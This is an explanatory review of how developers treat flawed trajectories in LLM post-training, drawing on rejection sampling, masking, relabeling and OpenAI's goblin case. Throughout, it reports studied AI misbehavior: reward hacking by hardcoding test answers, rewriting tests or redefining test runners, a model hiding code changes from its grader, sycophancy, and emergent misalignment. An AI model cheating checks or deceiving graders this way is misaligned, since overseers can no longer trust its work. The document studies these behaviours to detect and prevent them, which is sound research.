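# What to do with flawed trajectories in post-training: discard, rewrite or label as negative

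## Flawed trajectories and the three ways to treat them

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from a huge body of text. The resulting model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant or an agent, mostly using trajectories. A trajectory is a full record of one attempt at a task, including the prompt, the model's reasoning, its actions, the tool results and the final answer. Some trajectories contain mistakes, cheating or unwanted habits. The developer can discard such a trajectory, have a model rewrite it, or train the model on it as a negative example.

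### How post-training uses trajectories

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides post-training into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the tokens of example responses more likely. Preference learning compares two whole responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the chosen one relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts, called rollouts, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually combine all three. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million SFT examples, then about a million preference pairs, then RL on roughly 10,000 prompts.

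Much of this material now comes from models. To build DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, the developers began with more than 100,000 reasoning samples from an earlier RL model and ran large-scale RL. They then drew many new responses from the resulting model, kept the ones that passed a filter (a method called rejection sampling), and fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples. When one model's trajectories are used to train the next, the new model can learn any flaw that gets past the filter.

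Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026) calculate in *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* that one RL run in the published recipe for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra produced about 1.46 million trajectories (512 prompts per step, 16 attempts each, over 178 steps). They also cite a measurement that generating trajectories took 87% of the energy used to post-train another model, OLMo 3 32B Think. A failed attempt has therefore already used energy before developers decide what to do with it. Developers ordinarily throw these trajectories away and generate new ones from the finished model when they want to train a smaller one.

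Practice varies widely. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes putting successful trajectories from preliminary RL runs back into the SFT data. *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes using a teacher model to correct incorrect responses and adding the corrected versions to an SFT set of about 5.27 million examples. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), the developers of the open K2-Horizon models generated trajectories for one phase of SFT mainly with two other labs' models and used every trajectory without checking correctness. Lambert notes that models can recover from some noise in SFT data if further training stages follow, which makes this approach less risky, at least for plain errors.

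### Three kinds of flaw

The simplest flaw is a wrong result, such as when a model answers 3/8 to a probability problem whose correct answer is 5/8. Graders can detect this by comparing the result with an answer key.

A trajectory can also reach a right result by bad means. For example, an agent asked to repair a function might pass the visible tests by writing code that returns the expected values for those tests and nonsense for every other input. This is reward hacking, getting a high score by exploiting a fault in the scoring instead of doing the task. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, count a solution as a hack if it passes the visible tests but fails a second set that the model never sees. Anthropic (2026) reports that during some training exercises its model Claude hid code changes from the automated grader to pass. Rejection sampling that relies on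 the grader would keep such a run as a success. Detecting it requires hidden tests or a reader who checks the steps.

The remaining kind of flaw is an unwanted trait in an otherwise good answer. For example, a user submits a correct solution to a mathematics problem, and the model praises the user before solving the problem correctly itself. Nothing in the answer is false, so no test of the result will detect the flaw. Zhao and colleagues trained models on such data and then measured how often they confirmed solutions that were wrong. The praise did no harm in the training data, because every user was right, but the concern is that a model may learn from it to confirm wrong solutions too.

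Traits matter most for a model's character because a model may learn a general disposition from a narrow habit. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) provide the best-known evidence in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every response was code with a security hole and no comment or explanation. As expected, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to coding, for example saying that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The rate rose to about 50% with the stronger GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

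In one control, the user in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code, for example for teaching, and the same code did not produce similar misbehavior. Faulty code alone therefore can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's perceived intent makes the difference, since planting a vulnerability in a stranger's program implies something about the assistant's character that supplying one on request does not.

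Later papers develop this idea. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an "inference" account, in which the model uses training data as evidence about who produced them and updates its internal estimate of the author it is imitating. Because the model relies on that estimate everywhere, its behavior changes well beyond the training task. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarizes a similar theory called the persona selection model, in which insecure code fits a malicious or sarcastic character better than a competent assistant, so training on it shifts the model toward such characters. The inference account has some experimental support. In one 14-billion-parameter model, blocking a small set of internal directions during fine-tuning prevented the broad misalignment, and injecting them into the original model produced it.

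A fair objection to these experiments is that all their fine-tuning data have the flaw, while a real post-training set might contain a few flawed records among millions of good ones. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites Minder and colleagues' argument that narrow training is an unrealistic stand-in for full training and that experimenters should mix in benign data. This is a good reason not to apply the 20% or 50% figures to a production model, but a weaker reason to ignore small traits, because OpenAI's goblins, described below, spread through a production model.

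### The treatments as weights

All three treatments fit into one formula. Write $\tau$ for a trajectory and $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the text it is learning to produce in it, which is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens. A training step then changes the parameters roughly in proportion to

$$\sum_{\tau} w(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau).$$

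The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)$ is the direction in parameter space that raises the trajectory's log-probability fastest. The weight $w(\tau)$ sets how far the parameters move in that direction, and a negative weight moves them the opposite way. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced the RL algorithm GRPO, writes SFT, rejection sampling, preference learning and RL in this form and calls the weight the "gradient coefficient". In SFT the weight is 1 for every example, so a developer who leaves a flawed trajectory in an SFT set is training the model to produce the flaw.

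Discarding a trajectory sets its weight to zero. The model then probably misses whatever it could have learned from the attempt, especially on hard problems, where few attempts succeed.

Rewriting replaces the flawed text and trains on the replacement with a positive weight. The likely drawback is that the replacement may be unlike anything the model would write itself, and may carry habits of the model that wrote it.

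Negative labeling keeps the flawed text but gives it a negative weight. Training then makes the model less likely to produce that text without specifying what to produce instead, and this process has no natural stopping point.

The last point follows from the logarithm. Training on a good trajectory can raise its log-probability only to zero, so the gain is bounded. But the negative log-probability of a bad trajectory grows without limit as its probability approaches zero. It is 2.3 when the probability is one in ten and 13.8 when it is one in a million. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) shows that without safeguards, the term for bad trajectories eventually wrecks the model.

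The effect of a negative label depends on where the trajectory came from. On-policy data are trajectories that the model being trained has just produced. Once such a trajectory becomes improbable, the model rarely produces it again, so training stops pushing its probability down. Off-policy data come from another model or a much earlier version of the same one, and a bad example stays in the file, so training keeps pushing its probability down however low it already is. When Le Roux and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on school mathematics problems with increasingly off-policy data, plain negative weights caused accuracy to fall substantially. Their remedy shrinks the negative weight as the model becomes less likely to produce the trajectory.

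RL routinely uses negative weights. GRPO samples a group of attempts at one prompt and weights each attempt by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct and rewards are 1 or 0, each correct attempt gets a weight of about 1.7 and each incorrect one about −0.6. In the DeepSeekMath experiments, GRPO beat a form of rejection sampling that also drew fresh attempts from the current model but ignored the incorrect ones. But GRPO also varied its weights with the size of the reward, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of penalizing failures.

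The coefficient in DeepSeekMath's version can also vary by token, so a developer can weight one bad passage differently from the good work around it.

### The OpenAI goblin case

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents how a trait of this kind spread through a widely used product. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI looked into its verbal tics and found that it was using "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often, mostly in metaphors. The increase did not seem alarming at the time, but mentions of such creatures became much more frequent with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found where they clustered.

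ChatGPT then offered a choice of personalities. One of them, Nerdy, used a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) to make the model a playful, enthusiastic mentor who undercuts pretension with humor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, so goblin mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response under Nerdy as elsewhere.

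The prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare RL outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs on the same task that did not. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it tended to score outputs with either word higher than those without. Nobody had intended to reward these words, but the responses that contained them kept getting larger weights in the formula.

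OpenAI had applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions without the prompt grew by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. Recycling rollouts into SFT data could then spread the habit further. Playful answers earn reward and some of them contain the tic, so the tic becomes more common in rollouts and then enters the SFT data. When OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

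This evidence is observational. OpenAI did not report training a second GPT-5.5 on clean SFT data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the increase came from recycled text and how much came directly from the RL reward. Zhao and colleagues reproduced the spread under controlled conditions in small models. They fine-tuned models to mention goblins under one system prompt and tested them under others. The habit spread widely when trained under "You are a helpful assistant", but stayed mostly confined to the training prompt when trained under some other prompts. Across 120 models and four behaviors, habits tended to spread further when the model's internal representation of the training prompt was closer to that of its default persona. The correlation between distance from the default and narrowness of spread was 0.72 for one model family and 0.59 for the other. Earlier fine-tuning without a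 system prompt could also make later habits spread more widely, which is a problem for post-training with many stages.

OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. It also removed the training reward that favored the creatures and discarded training data containing creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added a stopgap to the instructions that Codex gives the model. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the model must never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Such an instruction suppresses the words but leaves the learned tendency in place. OpenAI published no figures for a model trained after the repair, so the effect of discarding the data, separate from removing the reward,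 is unknown.

The filter was possible because a goblin is easy to search for, although OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons belonged to the same tic, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Other traits are much harder to search for. Betley and colleagues had a model continue number sequences under an instruction to be "evil and misaligned", deleted the instruction, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the numbers alone. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, most strongly when the questions resembled the training format. Numbers from a model without that instruction had almost no such effect. A filter could have looked for 666 and 911, which appeared often, but the data contained no hostile sentence to flag. *Innocuous-Seeming Data* mentions a still harder case, in which training on outdated bird taxonomy, which no list of forbidden words would catch, shifted a model's apparent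 identity.

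## Discarding flawed trajectories without losing the hard problems

Most developers discard failed trajectories before SFT, and this usually works better than training on everything. Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on trajectories that GPT-4 had generated in WebShop, a simulated online store. The model completed 37.2% of test tasks after training on all 11,338 trajectories and 46.4% after training on only the 4,106 successful ones. With a quarter of the data, the two versions tied at 39.6%. But successful trajectories come mostly from easy tasks, so filtering for success also makes the training set easier.

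### How rejection sampling works

Rejection sampling needs tasks with an automatic check, such as an answer key or software tests. It has four steps, which some developers repeat with the improved model.

1. A model makes several attempts at each task. This can be the model in training or a stronger teacher.
2. A program checks each attempt and records a pass or a fail.
3. The developer deletes the failures and sometimes applies a further filter to the passes.
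4. SFT makes the text of every surviving trajectory more likely.

*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a typical case. The developers ran Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct ten times on each programming task, kept the 6,548 trajectories whose code passed the tests, and fine-tuned the same model on them. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, rose from about 11% to about 20%.

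Current projects do the same thing on a larger scale. *Marathoner* (2026) had a teacher model, Kimi K3, attempt 53,000 tasks in each of three harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools). It kept only the runs that passed every unit test, which left 40,820 trajectories. If the teacher made one attempt per task in each harness, about 26% of its runs passed.

Step 3 includes an optional filter because a trajectory can pass without the work being good. *Open Data Synthesis For Deep Research* (2025) trained agents to answer questions through long web searches. It first kept the trajectories with correct answers, then used a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to look for shortcuts in the searching and reasoning.

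### Why the survivors are mostly easy

Let $p$ be a task's pass rate and $k$ the number of attempts. The expected number of survivors is $kp$. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one survivor is $1-(1-p)^k$. With eight attempts at each of three problems, this gives:

| Pass rate | Expected survivors | Share of expected data | Chance of no survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.2 | 73.8% | 1 in 100 million |
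| 0.3 | 2.4 | 24.6% | 5.8% |
| 0.02 | 0.16 | 1.6% | 85% |

The hard problem makes up a third of the tasks but only 1.6% of the training data, and about 85% of the time the training set contains no examples of it. A developer would need 149 attempts at the hard problem to have a 95% chance of at least one success, and 360 attempts to expect as many successes as in eight attempts at the easy problem.

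Real datasets have the same bias. *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined MetaMathQA, a set of synthetic solutions to mathematics problems. Rejection sampling had produced no correct response for 51.1% of the hardest problems in MATH, its source collection. The hardest level was the largest group of problems in MATH, yet it accounted for only 10.5% of the responses in MetaMathQA.

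Stronger models solve more of the hard problems, but not all of them. In *FailForge* (Lv, E and colleagues, 2026), the teacher Kimi K2.6 attempted 2,401 programming tasks five times each. It failed all five attempts on 832 tasks (35%), and ordinary rejection sampling would drop those tasks.

Lv and colleagues also found some evidence that the missing tasks matter. Keeping the training set the same size, they replaced part of it with successful trajectories on tasks that the teacher had first failed and later solved with guidance. A 4-billion-parameter student's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 59.6% to 63.8%. The guidance may have improved those trajectories in other ways, so the difficulty of the tasks may not explain the whole gain. Some tasks on which every attempt fails are still worth discarding, because they have a wrong answer key or tests that no correct solution could pass.

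### Cheating and difficulty

Filtering out cheating also changes the difficulty of the data, because cheating gives the biggest advantage on problems where honest attempts rarely pass. Suppose a model honestly solves the hard problem above in 2% of attempts and gets past the check by cheating in another 10%, while it cheats on the easy problem in only 1%. About 83% of the passing runs on the hard problem are then cheats, against about 1% on the easy one. If the developer catches the cheating, the hard problem loses most of its few passing runs. Otherwise, training on those runs mostly teaches the model to cheat. Making more attempts doesn't reduce the share of cheats, since honest and dishonest passes grow in the same proportion.

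These rates are invented, but there is experimental evidence that harder problems lead to more cheating. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with RL on programming problems. The model could bypass the evaluation by redefining the function that runs the tests, a loophole the prompt didn't mention. Passing the tests earned 3 points and code that compiled earned 0.5.

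The experiment used three problem sets of equal size. Before training, the model solved 20% of the hard set, 38% of the medium set and 49% of the easy set. Each set was used for ten training runs with different random seeds. A run counted as reward hacking if responses that used the loophole outnumbered correct ones, or if the model's answers had degenerated.

Without monitoring, models hacked in 100% of the runs on the hard set and 60% of the runs on the easy set. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easy set in these 400-step runs. On a shared test set with the loophole closed, models trained on the easy set scored about 4 points higher at the end of training. Wong and colleagues extended the easy runs to 800 steps and saw only minor changes in hacking, so easier data seems to prevent some hacking rather than just delay it.

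They suggest that easier problems give the model more reward for correct answers, which competes with the reward for hacking. This is plausible because GRPO, the algorithm they used, weights each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem. On a problem with a 2% pass rate, a group of 16 attempts contains no honest success 72% of the time. If one attempt in such a group is a hack, it gets a large positive weight, and there is no honest solution to reinforce. At a pass rate of 49%, almost every group contains several honest solutions.

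This is one small model, and with ten seeds the main result is 6 runs against 10. Easier data didn't help everywhere, either. In another environment, where the model wrote biographies and could raise its score by inventing facts, switching to easier problems slightly weakened one of the interventions against hacking. (The same paper compares dropping flagged rollouts with penalizing them, which a later section covers.)

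Still, it is a reason not to treat every shift toward easy problems as damage. If the check has loopholes, training on the hard problems may teach more cheating than skill, and a developer may do better to leave them out until the check improves. If the check is sound, the hard problems are probably worth recovering. Wong and colleagues studied RL, so applying their result to SFT on filtered data is an extrapolation. A filter for cheating can also leave a trait behind in the runs that pass, as the next section explains.

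### Capping the easy problems

The easiest remedy is to cap the number of trajectories per problem. With a cap of two, the three problems in the table yield about 3.8 trajectories instead of 9.8, and the hard problem's share rises from 1.6% to about 4%. But a cap only removes easy data, so it can't add solutions for problems that have none.

*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) includes a small test of caps on the number of successful trajectories kept per task. A 7-billion-parameter model produced 172 successful trajectories from only 36 tasks. Fine-tuning on all of them gave a model that resolved 9.3% of 300 test issues. A cap of two, favoring runs with fewer steps, left 62 trajectories and gave 9.7%, which is one more issue. A cap of one gave 9.0% and a cap of three gave 7.7%.

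That pattern is too irregular to show that capping improves the model. It does suggest that much of the easy data was redundant, since the cap of two gave about the same result with just over a third of the trajectories.

### Making more attempts at hard problems

A developer can instead sample more responses to problems with low pass rates. DART-Math is the best-known early example. Tong and colleagues estimated each problem's difficulty from its fail rate, the share of sampled responses with a wrong final answer. They used a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model to build two datasets of about 590,000 responses each. For the "Uniform" dataset, they sampled until each problem had 40 correct responses. For "Prop2Diff", the target rose in proportion to difficulty, up to 192 correct responses for the hardest problems. They capped the number of attempts per problem in both datasets.

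They compared these with a dataset of the same size that the same model generated by ordinary rejection sampling. Prop2Diff improved average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 4.5 points for both Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, but by only about 1 point for Llama 3 70B and DeepSeekMath-7B. Tong and colleagues suspect that the stronger models had already learned most of what they could from these problems, and that new problems would have helped them more than new solutions. On GSM8K, an easy benchmark, Prop2Diff did slightly worse than ordinary rejection sampling for all four models, by 0.6 to 1.4 points.

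The number of solutions per problem also mattered. When Tong and colleagues made sure that ordinary rejection sampling included at least one solution to each hard problem, accuracy on the difficult MATH benchmark barely improved. On the easier GSM8K benchmark, guaranteeing one response per problem raised accuracy by about 8 points when the dataset was small.

This required a great deal of sampling. Reaching the Prop2Diff target for 90% of problems would have taken a little over 15 million responses, but Tong and colleagues went past 95%, which took about 150 million responses and 160 GPU-days. They note that stopping at 85% or 90% might have reduced accuracy only slightly. They set aside the risk that a correct final answer can follow from bad reasoning. That risk is greater for problems with thousands of attempts and few sound solutions, because more flawed responses have a chance to reach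 the right answer by luck and be kept.

Generating mathematics responses with a small model takes little compute, but agent runs take much more, and a few extra attempts recover much less. Lv and colleagues gave the 832 failed programming tasks five more attempts each. The teacher solved 119 of them, or 14.3%, using about 123 million tokens per recovered task. If every task had the same pass rate, it would be about 3% per attempt. More likely, some tasks had a moderate pass rate and many had one close to zero, so each further round would recover fewer.

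Adding the 119 tasks recovered by extra attempts to the training data raised the 4-billion-parameter student's score on SWE-bench Verified from 59.6% to 63.0%. Nearly all the training runs came from the OpenHands harness, and the gain disappeared when Lv and colleagues tested in Claude Code instead, where the score went from 59.6% to 59.4%. Giving the teacher written advice based on its earlier failures recovered 218 tasks, but this method is close to rewriting, so a later section covers it.

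*EvoCUA* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer through its screen, describes a compromise in which the number of attempts at each task depends on the agent's current success rate. Most of the compute goes to tasks the agent solves only some of the time. This avoids wasting attempts on easy tasks, but it doesn't target the hardest ones.

### Masking the bad steps

The other way to learn from hard problems is to use the good parts of failed runs. A programming agent that submits a wrong fix may still have found the right files, read them sensibly and written a good test.

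Masking keeps such a trajectory but excludes its bad steps from the loss. Write $a_t$ for the text that the model produces at step $t$, and $h_t$ for everything in the trajectory before it. The loss is

$$-\sum_t w_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t),$$

where $w_t$ is 0 for a bad step and 1 for any other. Discarding the trajectory sets every $w_t$ to 0. Under masking, a bad step has no direct effect on the loss, but it remains part of $h_t$ for all later steps.

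The simplest form of masking relies on error messages. The developers who trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on its own successes, described above, masked the turns in which a badly formatted command had triggered an error. *SWE-Lego* (2026) describes a similar rule that searches the terminal output for error messages and masks the step that caused each one. It exempts errors that arise from reproducing a bug or running tests, since those are part of good debugging. The rule improved the model by more than 2 points.

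A wrong edit often triggers no error message, so salvaging failed runs requires a judge that can read them. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi et al., 2026) used Claude 4 Sonnet as a critic. The prompt told it to work out the shortest correct path to a solution and then label each step as good, unnecessary or harmful. Only harmful steps got a weight of 0. The critic didn't know whether the run had succeeded.

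They took 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs from SWE-smith, a public dataset of programming-agent trajectories in which 61% of runs had failed. Labeling the failed runs cost $660, or about 13 cents each. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on different combinations of these runs and ran each model seven times on SWE-bench Verified.

| Training data | Issues resolved, average | Issues resolved at least once in seven runs |
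|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.0% | not reported |
| Failed runs, unmasked | 28.5% | 42.3% |
| Failed runs, masked | 29.7% | 43.2% |
| Successful and failed runs, both unmasked | 28.5% | 43.8% |
| Successful runs only (discarding) | 30.9% | 45.8% |
| Successful runs unmasked, failed runs masked | 32.2% | 45.8% |
| Successful and failed runs, both masked | 29.4% | 41.2% |

Training a student model only on a teacher's failed runs quadrupled the student's original score. JetBrains Research's blog post *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes this to the teacher's strength, since the student learns how a better model reasons and uses its tools even when the final fix is wrong.

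Masking beat discarding by 1.3 points (32.2% against 30.9%), with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3. The 3.7-point gain in the paper's abstract is relative to training on all 10,000 runs unmasked. The advantage over discarding is only slightly larger than the average gap of 1.1 points between two models that differed only in their training seed. Slinko and colleagues report repeated training only for the models that used failed runs alone, where masking gained 1.1 points. The masked mixture was also twice as large as the set of successful runs, but size can't be the whole explanation, because the unmasked mixture was just as large and did worse than discarding.

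The last column, the share of issues resolved at least once in seven runs, matters more for hard problems. It was 45.8% for both discarding and masking. Adding masked failures therefore seems to have made the student more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time, without increasing the number it could solve.

The critic was also weak. Slinko and colleagues compared its labels with their own on 444 steps and found that it caught only 28% of the harmful ones, and that 40% of the steps it labeled harmful were not. Most harmful steps therefore stayed in the loss. The critic's errors may also explain why masking the successful runs as well lowered the score to 29.4%, below plain discarding. Successful runs contain fewer harmful steps to catch, so wrongly masked good steps probably do more damage there. JetBrains Research says that a lenient critic leaves too many mistakes in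 and a strict one removes too much good work, so developers have to tune the critic for each dataset.

### What masking leaves in the context

JetBrains Research considered two other ways to salvage a failed run, and chose masking partly because it is simpler. Cutting the run off at the first mistake loses everything useful that came later, and deleting the bad steps and joining the rest produces a history that never happened. Masking preserves the real sequence of events. A possible benefit is that when the agent makes a mistake and then repairs it, the model trains on the repair with the mistake still in its context. In one of their examples, an agent writes a test script with a faulty line at step 5 and corrects it at step 7.

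In a failed run, however, the agent may never repair its mistake. For example, it might edit the wrong file and then take ten steps that make sense only if that edit was right. A critic that misses 72% of harmful steps may well label those ten as productive, and the model is then trained to continue after a mistake without correcting it. Training heavily on contexts that contain mistakes might also lead the model to treat bad steps as normal, even though the loss never rewards it for producing the masked ones.

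Slinko and colleagues measured only how many issues the finished models resolved. Their results support masking, but don't show whether the models learned to recover from mistakes or came to treat bad steps as normal. A direct test would start each model just after a known mistake and count how often it recovers. It would also count the new mistakes each model makes in ordinary runs.

Lan and colleagues come closer to testing recovery. They noticed that their student model could complete a shopping task from the beginning but failed when started just after a mistake by the expert, GPT-3.5. In one case the customer wanted a black wall lamp, and GPT-3.5 clicked on a table lamp before going back to search again. The student could find a suitable lamp by itself, but when it started from the wrong product page, it didn't go back.

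Their method, Exploring Expert Failures, uses such restarts to find the useful parts of a failed run:

1. The student starts from several evenly spaced points in the expert's run and tries to finish the task.
2. If it succeeds from some point, the expert's actions up to there were probably helpful, and they can join the training data together with the student's successful ending.
3. If it succeeds from one point but fails from the next, the expert's actions in between probably did harm. The later point becomes a state that requires recovery.
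4. If some other attempt passes through that state and still succeeds, the model trains on the actions after the state, with everything before it masked.

Every recovery in this training set therefore ends in success, unlike the masked failures in Step Rejection Fine-Tuning. On WebShop, the resulting model completed 58.4% of tasks, compared with 53.6% for rejection sampling with the same number of attempts per task. Adding runs from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker and much cheaper expert, raised this to 62.0%, though with nearly twice as many attempts. On ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, the method reached 68.5%, compared with 62.5% for rejection sampling.

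Lan and colleagues also found that the "Back" action, which abandons a chosen product and returns to the search page, appeared in a larger share of their model's successful tasks than of the baselines'. This is the best sign of learned recovery in these experiments, but it is indirect. The model also trained on the expert's helpful actions, and the comparison doesn't separate their effect from that of the recovery examples. None of this work tests the opposite worry, that mistakes in the context make a model more likely to err.

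The method also requires an environment that can restart from any point. That is easy in a simulated shop but much harder when an agent has sent emails or changed a live database.

### Giving a failed run a different goal

*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) keeps the trajectory unchanged and changes the task. The idea comes from Hindsight Experience Replay, a 2017 method for training RL agents. A run that failed at one goal may correctly demonstrate another. For example, an agent that compared seven suppliers and found nothing under the price limit has still compared the suppliers properly.

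AgentHER has four stages. The first classifies the failure and discards runs with nothing usable. The second lists what the agent found or did. In the third, one language model writes a new request that the run would satisfy, and a different model checks it against the record of the run. Both models must be sufficiently confident, and the first gets up to three tries. The last stage turns the accepted pairs of requests and runs into training data for SFT and preference learning.

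Ding tested this on WebArena, a set of simulated websites, with 500 successful and 3,000 failed runs by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The pipeline accepted 71.5% of the failures, for about $3 in total. Human annotators checked a sample of the accepted pairs and found 97.1% of them valid. After training on the successes alone, Qwen2.5-7B completed 17.8% of separate test tasks. With the relabeled failures added, it completed 26.5%.

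With randomly assigned goals, the score was 20.4%, still above training on successes alone, so part of the gain seems to come from having more examples of agent behavior, whatever goal they are paired with. Removing preference learning from the full method reduced its score from 26.5% to 24.0%.

AgentHER is also a weak remedy for the loss of hard problems, because the new goal tends to leave out whatever made the old one hard. For example, a request for a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou that had a vegan menu and was open after 9 pm on Sundays became a request for the best-rated Italian restaurant there with a vegan menu. The relabeled goals do add variety, covering 14 of 18 task types compared with 11 for the successful runs, but the original tasks are still missing from the training set.

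In the paper's other worked example, the agent's final report is wrong for both the original goal and the new one. The user wanted a list of a software project's open issues that nobody had updated for 30 days. The agent found 11 open issues, saw that 8 were recent, and reported "8 open issues, all recent, no stale issues found", overlooking the other three. The new goal is to list all open issues assigned to the user, with their labels and dates. Both models accepted the pair because the agent had retrieved all 11 issues along the way, even though it reported only 8.

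Ding's first stage discards runs with major flaws, namely invented observations, contradictory reasoning or serious misuse of tools. Without the distinction between major and minor flaws, the final score fell by 1.5 points, even though more failed runs entered the training set.

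## Traits that remain after flawed trajectories are discarded

Suppose a teacher model sometimes cheats on programming tests, and a developer deletes the cheating runs, then trains a student model on the rest. The student may still learn to cheat. The filter may miss some cheating runs, and some runs that end in honest code may contain reasoning about how to get around the tests. If the teacher and the student started from the same base model, even text unrelated to programming may carry a statistical trace of the teacher's habits.

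### Cheating runs that pass the filter

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) measures how much damage a few missed cheats can do. Its environment is based on Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. The model receives two files it can edit, one with the numbers and a blank for the solution, the other with the test. An honest model fills in the blank, while a cheating one changes the target to something it can reach or rewrites the test so that it always passes. A separate program can check every answer exactly, which is rarely possible in real software work.

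The teacher was OpenAI's o4-mini. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 of its attempts and kept the 15,599 that passed the editable test, as in ordinary rejection sampling. In about 190 of these (1.2%), o4-mini had cheated. Nobody had asked it to, but it sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution.

They fine-tuned small open models on this set and then gave them RL on 4,000 new problems, with a reward for passing the editable test. For comparison, they ran the same RL on eight models without SFT, and only two learned to cheat. Of the other six, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated in more than 96% of attempts in the final evaluation when RL followed SFT on the teacher's trajectories, and they solved fewer problems honestly as cheating increased. With the same SFT, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated at all.

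Right after SFT, every model's cheating rate on the game was close to zero, so a developer who tested the models on it then would have found almost nothing wrong.

After SFT and RL, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also cheated more on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Among its solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% to 38%. These cheats mostly hardcoded the answers to the visible tests, whereas in the game the model had rewritten the test itself. So the model seems to have learned a general tendency to cheat as well as a particular trick.

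A further experiment varied the share of cheats in a set of 2,000 trajectories. Three 3-billion-parameter models generally began cheating later with 5% cheats than with 10% or 20%, and two of them also ended at a lower rate. Qwen2.5-3B cheated in about 60% of attempts after RL with no SFT, but in only about 19% after SFT on the set with 5% cheats. The honest examples in that set may have reduced its cheating, so the balance of honest and cheating examples may matter as well as the number of cheats.

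Khalifa and colleagues then compared several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one, inoculation prompting, they told the model during training to use the loophole and left that instruction out afterwards (a later section explains how this works).

| Remedy | Cheating | Problems solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all cheats before SFT | Near zero throughout RL | About 78%, the highest |
| Penalize cheating during RL | Below 20% | Recovers and keeps improving |
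| Inoculation prompting during RL | Almost none without the instruction | Drops early, then partly recovers |
| Mild warning in the prompt | Below 20% | Levels off near 40% |
| Strict warning in the prompt | Below 20% | Falls to zero |

Removing about 190 of the 15,599 trajectories prevented the problem, which is good evidence that those trajectories caused it. It also suggests that the teacher's remaining trajectories did little harm, even though they came from a model that sometimes cheats. But Khalifa and colleagues could identify every cheat. Filtering requires identifying cheats only once, before training, while a penalty requires a detector that runs throughout RL. In this game, a simple file comparison would be enough for the penalty, because every cheat edits something that an honest player leaves alone.

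### Shortcuts behind plausible reasoning

Many shortcuts leave no edited file. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, studied mathematics problems whose prompts leaked the correct answer, disguised as a problem ID. A model could copy the answer and write a plausible derivation around it. To detect this, the researchers replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one. They counted a solution as a hack if the model was right when the prompt contained the correct answer but wrong when it contained the false one.

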